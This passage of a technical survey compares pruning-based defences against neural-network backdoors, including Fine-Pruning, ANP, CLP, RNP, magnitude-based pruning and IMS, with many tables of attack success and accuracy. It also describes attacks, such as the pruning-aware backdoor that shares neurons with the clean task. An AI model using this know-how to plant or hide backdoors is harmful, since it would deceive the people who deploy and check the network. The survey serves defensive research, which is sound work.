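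### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

The idea goes back to the traffic-sign experiments in *BadNets*, which compared the average outputs of neurons in the last convolutional layer on pictures with and without the trigger. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger didn't affect the other neurons. These groups also influenced the network's answers. When the researchers strengthened the groups' responses and then adapted the detector to Swedish signs, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 45.1% on triggered signs, but only from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean signs.

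In a simpler network for handwritten digits, some first-layer filters seemed to respond specifically to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found no such filters in the traffic-sign detector. They suspect that this network detects the trigger over several layers, as it does ordinary objects, because signs and triggers appear in its images at many sizes and angles.

Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to spare capacity. If a network can learn a backdoor and still classify clean inputs as well as before, the ordinary task can't have needed all its neurons. The networks they studied use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. Liu and colleagues call a neuron dormant on an input if it outputs zero. The dormant-neuron hypothesis is that a backdoor uses neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. They also found such neurons in backdoored networks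 for recognising faces and speech.

### Pruning the least active neurons first

With a clean set, a defender can use the hypothesis without knowing the trigger or the attacker's target. The pruning defence has three steps:

1. Run the clean set $D$ through the network and record each neuron's average output, $\bar a_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}a_k(x)$.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average.
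3. Measure accuracy on the clean set. Go back to step 2 unless accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer, where they expect each removal to have the largest effect. They observed roughly three phases. The first neurons removed are dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, so nothing changes. The next neurons respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so removing them lowers attack success while clean accuracy holds. Finally, pruning removes neurons needed for the ordinary task, and clean accuracy falls.

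The defender can measure clean accuracy but not attack success, so he can't tell when the second phase ends. He therefore keeps pruning until the third phase begins. This works if every neuron the backdoor needs is less active on clean inputs than the neurons the ordinary task needs. If some backdoor neurons are more active than that, he stops before removing them.

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on three backdoors, stopping once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

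| Network | Trigger | Attacker's aim | Attack success before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A pair of sunglasses | Identify any wearer as one chosen person | 99% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | A noise pattern | Change each spoken digit to the next one | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | A Post-it note | Cause any wrong classification | 98% | 35% |

In each network, attack success dropped sharply once the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. In a layer of 256 channels, as in the speech network, that is about 174 to 210. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point. This was unsurprising, because engineers had already found that they could remove many neurons from ordinary networks to save computation.

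### When clean and triggered inputs share neurons

Training does not force a backdoor to use dormant neurons. Liu and colleagues raised this objection themselves and showed that an attacker who controls training can use a "pruning-aware attack" to make clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. In their face-recognition network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both kinds of input, and the backdoor and the ordinary task shared the rest.

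Before pruning, these networks were as accurate on clean inputs as those with ordinary backdoors. The attack worked as well as the ordinary one on faces and speech, but on traffic signs it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary attack.

Pruning now reduced accuracy on clean inputs before it weakened the backdoor. In the face network, clean accuracy was below 23% by the time attack success dropped. In the speech network, reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor. On traffic signs, attack success stayed high even as clean accuracy fell.

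An attacker who can only contribute data can't carry out this attack as Liu and colleagues designed it, but their result shows that a backdoor doesn't need neurons of its own. They point out that a ReLU output has no upper limit, so a network can recognise a trigger by how strongly its neurons respond, even if the same neurons are active on clean inputs. A trigger could also work by suppressing neurons that are normally active.

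### Why Fine-Pruning combines two steps

Fine-Pruning is a defense against the pruning-aware attack. It prunes the network and then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on clean data, starting from the existing weights and taking small steps.

Fine-tuning alone can miss an ordinary backdoor because dormant neurons receive no gradient. Consider a neuron with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and output $a=\max(0,\,w\cdot u+b)$, where $u$ holds the outputs of the previous layer. Let $v$ be the weight that connects it to a neuron in the next layer, and $s$ the sum computed there. The gradients of the loss $\ell$ are

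$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\;\mathbf{1}[\,w\cdot u+b>0\,]\;u,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\;a .$$

The bracketed indicator is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is dormant, so both gradients are zero for a dormant neuron. If the neuron stays dormant on every clean example, clean data can't change its incoming or outgoing weights, however long fine-tuning lasts.

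Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs. If the attacker has instead put the backdoor into neurons that are active on clean inputs, fine-tuning can change them. Fine-tuning also restores some or all of the accuracy lost to pruning.

But altering a neuron doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning only rewards correct answers on clean inputs, and the network already gives those. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might supply weights from which fine-tuning settles on a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. With enough noise, fine-tuning would amount to training a new network from scratch, and they leave open how much noise is needed.

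The table gives attack success followed by clean accuracy in their experiments.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% / 97.8% | 0% / 97.8% | 0% / 97.8% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% / 97.4% | 0% / 97.8% | 0% / 97.7% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% / 99.0% | 43.5% / 99.0% | 2.0% / 98.8% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% / 98.8% | 52.0% / 98.8% | 0% / 98.6% |
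| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% / 84.9% | 92.1% / 85.7% | 28.8% / 87.3% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% / 82.0% | 41.9% / 87.2% | 36.6% / 87.4% |

Liu and colleagues treat attack and defence as a game in which the defender's utility is clean accuracy minus attack success. In the speech network, fine-tuning alone scores 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555 against the ordinary attack and 0.468 against the pruning-aware one. Fine-Pruning raises these to 0.968 and 0.986, so the defender should choose it whichever attack they expect. The attacker's best reply is the ordinary backdoor, which then succeeds only 2% of the time.

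The results support combining pruning with fine-tuning more strongly than they support the explanation for why it works. In the face network, fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary backdoor completely, even though it should not have been able to change dormant neurons. Fine-tuning may have weakened the signal reaching those neurons by changing earlier layers, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this. In the speech network, fine-tuning alone left the pruning-aware attack with a 52% success rate, and pruning first reduced this to zero. Pruning should have made little difference if it had removed only unused neurons.

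Traffic signs remained a problem, with success rates of 29% and 37% after Fine-Pruning. In this test, the attacker wanted any wrong answer, and Liu and colleagues calculated attack success as

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy on triggered inputs}}{\text{accuracy on clean inputs}} .$$

The repaired network classified 87.3% of clean signs correctly, so an attack success rate of 28.8% means it still classified about 62% of triggered signs correctly. Some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to the backdoor, because the trigger covers part of the sign. In a similar experiment by Gu and colleagues, a yellow square lowered an unpoisoned detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, which would count as an attack success rate of about 9%. The rates of 29% and 37% are still well above that.

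Fine-Pruning takes far less computation than training a new network. Fine-tuning AlexNet, the architecture of the speech network, took less than an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days. All three networks in the study were convolutional networks that used ReLU activations, and Liu and colleagues did not claim that the defence would work for every kind of deep network.

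### How far training settings matter

The separation between clean and backdoor neurons can break down even without a pruning-aware attacker. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, re-examined the defence that Garg had helped design. They note that the original observation came from networks trained with a single set of hyperparameters (training settings). When they varied the step size, batch size, starting weights and other settings, they found networks in which clean inputs also activated the backdoor neurons.

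One such network had the same sunglasses backdoor that pruning had removed completely in 2018, but this time Fine-Pruning lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.98% to 95.97%. Across nine backdoored networks, Fine-Pruning brought the rate below 20% just once, for a clean-label attack.

Another of their face networks had three triggers, each with its own target. After Fine-Pruning, the lipstick trigger still worked 52% of the time and the coloured-eyebrow trigger 82%, but the sunglasses trigger never worked. So the kind of trigger alone doesn't determine whether pruning will work. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning cut WaNet's attack success to 4.6% but left Blend's at 99.99%, according to *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*.

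The poisoning rate also matters. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) compares the internal features of clean and triggered inputs. The two groups were clearly separate at a poisoning rate of 10%, but mixed together at 1%. This suggests that experiments with heavily poisoned datasets may make backdoors look easier to isolate than they would be after an attack that poisons less of the data. However, these are features of whole inputs, so the result doesn't directly locate the backdoor in particular neurons.

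### Responding to the trigger and doing ordinary work

Researchers who know the trigger can measure how each neuron responds to it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, define the trigger-activated change of neuron $k$ as

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\lVert F_k(x)-F_k(T(x))\big\rVert_2 ,$$

where $F_k(x)$ is the neuron's output for picture $x$, and $T(x)$ is the same picture with the trigger added. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, they found a few channels in some layers with far higher values than the rest. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* found similarly prominent neurons after a range of common attacks when it plotted 512 neurons in each network, although its own attack spreads the backdoor more widely.

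These measurements support the view that a backdoor depends heavily on a few neurons, but they don't establish that those neurons are dormant on clean inputs. Suppose the trigger raises one neuron's output from 0 to 5 and another's from 10 to 15. Both have a trigger-activated change of 5, but Fine-Pruning would remove the first neuron early and might never reach the second.

*UNIT* (2024) reports that in backdoored ResNet-18 networks, the neurons responsible for the backdoor had much higher outputs on 1,000 triggered pictures than on 1,000 clean ones. This fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the strength of activation could carry the trigger's signal.

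Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, pruned the neurons with the highest peak activations from the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign classifier. This cut attack success from 81.61% to 48.42% and clean accuracy from 96.91% to 95.21%. Pruning more neurons lowered attack success only to 42.99%, while clean accuracy fell to 91.38%. High peak activation therefore helped locate the backdoor but didn't isolate it.

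A more direct test is to remove one neuron at a time and see what gets worse. Li, Jiang and Yi tested the filters of backdoored ResNet-18 networks this way in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024). Each filter produces one channel. They measured how much removing each filter raised the loss on clean pictures with their correct labels and on triggered pictures with the attacker's label. The loss on triggered pictures rises when the backdoor gets weaker.

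| Effect of removing the filter | Ordinary task gets worse | Ordinary task hardly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor gets weaker | Hybrid filter | Backdoor filter |
| Backdoor hardly changes | Clean filter | Redundant filter |

They found filters of all four kinds, including hybrid ones, in networks poisoned by attacks such as BadNets, Blend and WaNet. Removing a hybrid filter reduces accuracy somewhat, while keeping it leaves part of the backdoor in place. They assume that the clean and backdoor functions still use separate weights within a hybrid filter, but removing whole filters can't test this.

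### Beyond a single layer or neuron

Pruning only the last convolutional layer may also fail to remove a backdoor from residual networks such as ResNet-18. Each block in these networks has a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output, so a signal can bypass a convolutional layer. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) reports that the trigger activated almost the same channels in the last two blocks of a backdoored ResNet-18. If a defender removes a channel from only the final convolution, the earlier block's signal can still reach the classifier through the shortcut. The paper therefore groups corresponding channels across layers and prunes them together.

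Some experiments isolate a backdoor by removing individual weights instead of neurons. In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) repeatedly removed a trained network's smallest weights and retrained it. With more than 99.97% of the weights gone, a small ResNet still had a nearly intact backdoor, but its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures was close to chance. A backdoor can evidently work with very few connections. But this pruning destroys the ordinary task before the backdoor, and a defender wants the opposite. Chen and colleagues also used the poisoned dataset in each round of training, so the surviving weights may have relearned the backdoor, and the result doesn't show where the original network had stored it.

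In vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and exchange information between them, a backdoor can be easy to separate without having neurons of its own. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for a direction in the network's internal representation, meaning a particular combination of many neurons' outputs. They took the average difference between the representations of triggered and clean versions of the same pictures and scaled it to length 1, giving a vector $\hat r$. They then removed this direction from every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the shared representation:

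$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W .$$

Suppose a trigger raises the outputs of two neurons equally, and both neurons also carry ordinary information. Pruning both would delete all of that information. Removing only the direction in which they rise together would delete their average but keep the difference between them.

Across 33 backdoored transformers, this lowered average attack success from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was Blend on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The networks classified 64.7% of triggered pictures correctly after the change, up from 2.1%. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the remaining gap at least partly to the trigger distorting the pictures. They don't offer the method as a defence, because finding the direction this way requires knowing the trigger.

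## How do later pruning methods choose which neurons to remove?

Fine-Pruning, from Liu and colleagues, can miss backdoor neurons that are active on clean pictures. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't rank neurons by their trigger-activated change either. Later methods replace that measure with ones the defender can calculate from the network's weights and a few clean pictures, or from the weights alone.

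### Switching the backdoor on without the trigger

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for backdoor neurons by disturbing the network instead of its inputs. They multiply the incoming weights $w_k$ of neuron $k$ by $1+\delta_k$ and its bias $b_k$ by $1+\xi_k$. If $h$ holds the outputs of the previous layer, the neuron's output becomes

$$h_k=\phi\big((1+\delta_k)\,w_k\cdot h+(1+\xi_k)\,b_k\big).$$

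They then search for the perturbations that most raise the loss on clean pictures, with none larger than a budget $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\ \mathcal{L}\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of neurons, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own factor.

Suppose that on a clean picture the input term $w_k\cdot h$ is 1.0 and the bias is −0.9, so the neuron is nearly inactive, with an output of 0.1. With a budget of 0.4, the search can raise the weights by 40% and shrink the bias by 40%, which increases the output to 1.4 − 0.54 = 0.86 without the trigger. If the neuron belongs to a backdoor, it now pushes the network towards the attacker's class.

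The output of a neuron with a bias of +0.9 would rise by the same amount, from 1.9 to 2.66. If that neuron detects an ordinary feature already in the picture, a stronger response probably does less harm. The criterion therefore depends on both how far a neuron's output can move and how that neuron affects the network's answer.

Wu and Wang compared a clean ResNet-18 with two backdoored ones. With the same budget, the backdoored networks always made more errors, and they assigned most of the misclassified pictures to the attacker's class. This might have happened because relabelling had made that class larger. In their BadNets dataset, the target class had 7,250 pictures and every other class had 4,750. So they trained a clean network on a dataset with the same imbalance, and its error rate was almost the same as the ordinary clean network's.

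### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) gives each neuron a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. It looks for masks that keep the network accurate both normally and under perturbation:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

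Wu and Wang set $\alpha=0.2$, which puts four fifths of the weight on stability. The procedure is as follows:

1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Draw a batch of clean pictures, start from random perturbations and take one large step towards a higher loss.
3. Adjust the masks to lower the combined loss, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 2,000 rounds.
5. Set the weights of every neuron with a mask value below 0.2 to zero, and return the other neurons to full strength.

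ANP keeps all the biases and doesn't fine-tune the remaining weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. ANP therefore has few values to learn, so a small clean set can be enough.

Networks that use batch normalisation need an adjustment. This common component takes a neuron's sum $u$, standardises it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of that sum over a batch, and applies two learned parameters:

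$$\mathrm{BN}(u)=\gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{s}+\beta .$$

If ANP multiplied a neuron's weights and bias by 1.4, $u$, $\mu$ and $s$ would grow by the same factor and the output wouldn't change. ANP therefore perturbs $\gamma$ and $\beta$ instead, and Wu and Wang changed the masks in a similar way.

A perturbation can be too weak or too strong to expose the backdoor well. In a test with Blend and a perturbation budget of 0.1, finding the perturbation in one step left attack success at 65%, while ten steps reduced it to 0.9%. With a budget of 0.4, one step reduced it to 0.5%, but ten steps left it at 31%. Wu and Wang explain that an overly strong perturbation makes ordinary neurons sensitive too, so ANP can no longer tell them from the backdoor neurons.

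ANP was tested on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images against six attacks, and the results were averaged over five runs per attack. The attacks were BadNets, Blend, SIG, the label-consistent attack, and two versions of Dynamic, also called the input-aware attack.

| Defence | Average fall in attack success | Average fall in accuracy | Attack success left on Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, smaller steps | 85.24 points | 3.53 points | 47.17% |
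| Fine-tuning, larger steps | 94.55 points | 7.04 points | 10.20% |
| Fine-Pruning | 76.33 points | 2.00 points | 65.39% |
| ANP | 96.44 points | 1.47 points | 0.46% |

ANP brought the success rates of five of the six attacks below 1% and left the label-consistent attack at 3.98%. With only 50 clean images, it still kept the average success rate below 6% for every attack, but accuracy fell by between four and eight percentage points. With 5,000 images, accuracy fell by less than one point.

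The perturbations were important for telling the two kinds of neuron apart. When Wu and Wang trained the masks for clean accuracy alone, no mask value came close to zero. Pruning the neurons with the lowest values still weakened the backdoor once more than 5% of neurons were removed, but by then accuracy had also begun to fall sharply.

### Finding channels that amplify small changes

Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) needs no pictures at all. Zheng and colleagues start from the observation that a trigger is a small change to the input with a large effect on the output. A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $L$ for which

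$$\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert_2\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If a trigger of length 2 changes a channel's output by 10, that channel's constant must be at least 5.

Zheng and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the constant from the weights. For channel $k$ of layer $l$, with filter weights $w_k^{(l)}$, it is

$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\mathrm{Lip}}\le \lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\mathrm{Lip}}\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big),$$

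where $\sigma(W)$ is the spectral norm, the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so it adds nothing to the bound.

All channels in a layer share the product over earlier layers, so CLP only has to compare their own filters. It combines each filter with its batch normalisation, rearranges the weights into a matrix and calculates the spectral norm $\sigma_k$. It then prunes every channel for which

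$$\sigma_k>\mu_l+u\,s_l ,$$

where $\mu_l$ and $s_l$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values in the layer and the defender chooses $u$. If the mean is 1.0, the standard deviation 0.2 and $u=3$, CLP prunes the channels above 1.6.

This rule limits how much of a layer CLP can remove. At most a fraction $1/(1+u^2)$ of any set of numbers can lie more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean, so with $u=3$ CLP can remove at most 10% of a layer's channels. The limit protects accuracy, but if a backdoor occupied a fifth of the channels, at least half of the backdoor's channels would survive.

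In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, most of the channels with extremely large trigger-activated changes also had unusually high bounds. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP reduced average attack success from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered accuracy by 0.67 points. ANP, which used 500 clean images, left attack success at 18.23%, mainly because it failed against a version of BadNets in which the trigger shifts every class to the next one. On Tiny ImageNet, CLP reduced average attack success to 1.89%. CLP pruned a ResNet-18 in 2.87 seconds on a CPU, while the four methods that used data took 12 to 26 seconds on a GPU.

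Choosing $u$ is harder without data. Zheng and colleagues used 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet. The best value for VGG-16, an older architecture, was about 9, which didn't work for the other architectures. They recommend a value between 3 and 4 in general, but a defender with no trusted images can't measure how it affects accuracy.

### Unlearning the ordinary task

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, expose the backdoor by deliberately damaging the network's knowledge of everything else. Their method (RNP) has three steps:

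1. Unlearn the ordinary task by gradient ascent on the clean set, changing individual weights, and stop when accuracy is no better than guessing.
2. Freeze the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ and learn one mask value for each channel, so that the network classifies the same pictures correctly again.
3. Return to the original network and prune the channels whose mask values are below a threshold.

The first two steps solve opposite problems on the same data $D$:

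$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\,\ell\big(f(x;\theta),y\big),\qquad \min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\,\ell\big(f(x;m\odot\hat\theta),y\big).$$

RNP applies gradient ascent to trusted images, rather than to suspected poison as ABL does. It uses the resulting damaged weights to identify which channels to prune, then discards those weights.

Unlearning leaves the backdoor largely intact because clean pictures contain no trigger. The damaged network even tends to assign every clean picture to the attacker's class. Recovery can only scale whole channels, so it can't simply reverse the damage. Li and colleagues believe that recovery uses the backdoor neurons to replace the lost features, and that this lowers those neurons' mask values. A simpler possible explanation is that the network can't classify clean pictures correctly until recovery scales down the channels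 that push them towards the attacker's class.

On a network backdoored with BadNets, recovery without unlearning left attack success at 100%. Pruning straight after unlearning removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy to 40.5%. The complete procedure lowered attack success to 0.2% and kept accuracy at 92.2%.

Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, RNP used 500 clean pictures and lowered average attack success from 96.34% to 5.03% and accuracy from 93.54% to 92.18%. ANP left average attack success at 14.25%. Much of the difference came from a feature-collision attack, which makes poisoned pictures resemble the target class inside the network. ANP left that attack's success rate at 74.75%, and RNP left it at 1.80%. Li and colleagues suggest that perturbing neurons can't locate a backdoor whose features coincide with ordinary ones. ANP did better against the Dynamic attack, leaving a success rate of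 9.2% compared with 15.2% for RNP.

RNP works less well when the attacker poisons fewer images. In Li and colleagues' BadNets tests, accuracy after pruning was 92.2% with 5,000 poisoned images, 84.8% with 500 and 56.3% with 250. ANP lost more accuracy in each case, and with 500 poisoned images the attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time. Li and colleagues think the backdoor is better hidden among the ordinary neurons when fewer images are poisoned.

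More clean data can also make RNP worse. Against the Dynamic and label-consistent attacks, enlarging the clean set from 500 to 5,000 images reduced accuracy from almost 90% to less than 30%. RNP also performs less well on EfficientNet, a compact architecture with few spare neurons. It removed a BadNets backdoor from that network but lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 65.6%, while ANP lowered it to 34.3%.

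### Large weights that do little ordinary work

Li, Jiang and Yi found that some filters serve both the ordinary task and the backdoor. They rank filters by comparing the size of their weights with their effect on ordinary accuracy. Training normally includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights unless they help to lower the loss, so a filter with large weights should be doing something important. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters with the same effect on ordinary accuracy, presumably because they also contained the weights that respond to the trigger.

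The central step of their magnitude-based pruning is

$$\min_{m}\ \Big[\mathcal{L}(m\odot\theta)+\lambda\sum_j \lVert\theta_j\rVert_2\,m_j\Big],\qquad m_j\in[0,1],$$

where $\lVert\theta_j\rVert_2$ is the length of filter $j$'s weight vector and the loss uses clean pictures. With their setting of $\lambda=0.0005$, removing a filter of length 4 saves a penalty of 0.002, so the filter is worth keeping only if its removal would raise the loss by more than that. A filter of length 1 has to justify only a quarter as much.

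This step alone was enough against BadNets and WaNet. Some more advanced attacks create backdoor filters with small weights, which look like unused ones. Li, Jiang and Yi therefore shrink the clean weights first, by gradient ascent with weight decay:

$$\max_\theta\ \big[\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mu\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2\big].$$

They apply the penalty to the resulting network. Separately, they learn a second set of masks on the original network, with values between 1 and 2. These values grow for the filters that matter most to clean accuracy. They then add each filter's two mask values and prune the 30 filters with the lowest totals.

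Their comparison covers all the criteria described so far. The table gives attack success followed by clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Every method except CLP used 500 clean images. DFST uses a change in an image's style as its trigger, and LIRA learns an almost invisible trigger together with the network, so both require the attacker to control training.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP | Magnitude-based |
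|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 92.4% | 25.3% / 81.5% | 1.1% / 90.3% | 1.3% / 91.5% | 0.5% / 91.1% | 0.5% / 92.1% |
| Blend | 100% / 92.2% | 76.4% / 83.3% | 0.9% / 90.8% | 1.7% / 90.6% | 1.3% / 91.5% | 0.9% / 91.8% |
| WaNet | 98.8% / 92.1% | 69.7% / 80.5% | 8.9% / 91.1% | 6.4% / 90.6% | 4.0% / 91.6% | 3.6% / 91.8% |
| Feature collision | 100% / 93.6% | 98.0% / 88.9% | 77.4% / 86.0% | 65.9% / 80.2% | 1.6% / 89.4% | 1.9% / 91.2% |
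| DFST | 100% / 95.5% | 80.8% / 85.5% | 19.8% / 91.2% | 58.8% / 87.5% | 25.7% / 92.2% | 20.4% / 94.8% |
| LIRA | 97.8% / 91.2% | 90.5% / 86.6% | 21.3% / 84.2% | 60.6% / 80.4% | 18.6% / 89.8% | 9.7% / 89.3% |

The four later criteria all work well against BadNets, Blend and WaNet, but their results differ more on the other three attacks. CLP does worst of the four against DFST and LIRA, which makes sense if those backdoors don't rely on channels with outlying weights. Li, Jiang and Yi tuned the rival methods for the best performance against each attack, which favors those methods but which a real defender couldn't do.

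### Where to stop pruning

Each method ranks the neurons, but the defender still has to decide how many to prune. Li and colleagues' results for RNP on a BadNets network show how much this choice matters.

| Mask threshold | Neurons pruned | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 0.60 | 11 | 95.5% | 92.84% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.8% |
| 0.70 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.22% |
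| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 0.80 | 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

Between thresholds of 0.65 and 0.70, attack success falls by 81 points, but accuracy changes by only 0.6 points. The defender doesn't know the attack success rate. Among these thresholds, a defender who accepted an accuracy loss of up to one point would choose 0.65 and deploy a network with a working backdoor.

Li and colleagues prune until accuracy has dropped by about two points, which in this case allows a threshold of 0.70. Their rule resembles Fine-Pruning's and has the same weakness.

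Wu and Wang use a fixed mask value as the threshold instead. They tested BadNets backdoors in four architectures, and any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 gave high accuracy and low attack success in all of them. Pruning a fixed share of neurons worked less well. In a ResNet-18, attack success became low only after ANP had removed 5% of the neurons, but removing more than 5% from MobileNet-V2 greatly reduced its accuracy. Even with the fixed threshold, ANP failed to converge on MobileNet-V2 until they halved the perturbation budget.

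For the other settings, they suggest that a defender plant a known backdoor, tune ANP against it and use the same values on the suspicious network. A value of $\alpha$ that suited BadNets also suited Blend and the label-consistent attack. This approach is sensible, but it depends on the unknown attack behaving like the known one.

Li, Jiang and Yi avoid the question of accuracy by pruning a fixed number of neurons. But the number needed seems to vary with the attack. RNP removed 28 neurons for Blend, 92 for WaNet and 155 for feature collision.

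| Method | Clean pictures in the main tests | Computation | Where pruning stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 500 | 2,000 rounds of mask training | Mask value of 0.2 |
| CLP | None | A calculation on the weights | 3 standard deviations above the layer's mean, or 5 on Tiny ImageNet |
| RNP | 500 | Up to 20 passes of unlearning and 20 of recovery | Accuracy loss of about two points |
| Magnitude-based | 500 | 20 passes of unlearning, then mask training | 30 filters |

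Benchmarks can hide the problem by giving the defender information that a real defender wouldn't have. Xu and colleagues report in *TARE* that BackdoorBench chooses ANP's threshold by looking at attack success on the test set. With a rule that never uses attack success, ANP lowers the accuracy of a never-poisoned network by 6.44 points instead of 2.49. For language models, *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) similarly judges an accuracy threshold of 0.85 better than 0.95 because triggers changed fewer labels at 0.85, which a defender without the trigger couldn't have measured.

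### A wider test, and masks that work both ways

The most extensive comparison is less favourable to the later criteria. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) tests 288 combinations of eight attacks, four architectures, three datasets and three poisoning rates, and also varies the size of the clean set. The table gives median attack success, then the median accuracy reduction ratio (the paper's measure of lost accuracy), both multiplied by 100. IMS is the paper's own method.

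| Clean pictures per class | Fine-Pruning | ANP | RNP | IMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.5 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 0.0 | 71.1 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 17.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 / 6.2 | 25.2 / 0.0 | 80.6 / 0.0 | 4.7 / 9.8 |
| 100 | 12.4 / 0.4 | 16.7 / 0.0 | 80.6 / 0.0 | 4.2 / 6.5 |

Fine-Pruning, the oldest method, left lower attack success than ANP and RNP at every size of clean set. It also beat two pruning methods from 2024, which left median attack success of 32.0 and 34.5 with 100 pictures per class. Some of this reflects harder conditions, since the cases include EfficientNet and poisoning rates as low as 1%. But ANP and RNP may also have stopped pruning too early, because in a typical case they lost no accuracy (the zeros in their columns) and left the backdoor working. RNP didn't improve with more clean data.

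IMS (invertible masking using selection) tests its choice of neurons from both sides. If the right channels are in the mask, removing them should stop the backdoor, and keeping them while removing important clean channels should preserve it. Each channel has a pruning value $a$ and a selection value $s$, both between 0 and 1. With $q=1/(1+e^{-k(a-0.5)})$, where $k$ sets how sharp the choice is, the mask and its inverse simplify to

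$$a'=q+s(1-q),\qquad \bar a'=(1-q)+s\,q .$$

When $s$ is 1, both masks equal 1 and the channel stays in both versions of the network. When $s$ is 0, one mask keeps the channel and the other removes it. Most channels can therefore serve both tasks, so IMS doesn't have to divide the whole network into a clean half and a backdoored half.

IMS first learns masks that preserve the network's predictions on clean images, while the inverse masks destroy those predictions. It then alternates between two steps. The first searches for changes to clean images that alter the full network's prediction and have the same effect on the network with the inverse masks. Since that network lacks the channels most important to the clean task, such changes tend to exploit the backdoor and stand in for the unknown trigger. The second adjusts the masks so that the pruned network gives the original prediction despite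 the changes.

The method kept attack success low but also reduced accuracy, especially with two pictures per class. It was better than the other pruning methods at restoring the correct labels of triggered pictures. Results varied by attack, and Dunnett and colleagues name Blend as one of the harder cases.

A version of IMS adapted for vision transformers masks dimensions of the internal representation in each block. On traffic signs, median attack success was at most 6.9% for BadNets and 0.1% for BPP, an attack that slightly reduces the range of colours in a picture. For the input-aware attack, median success stayed between 67% and 73%.

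### Estimating the trigger's effect

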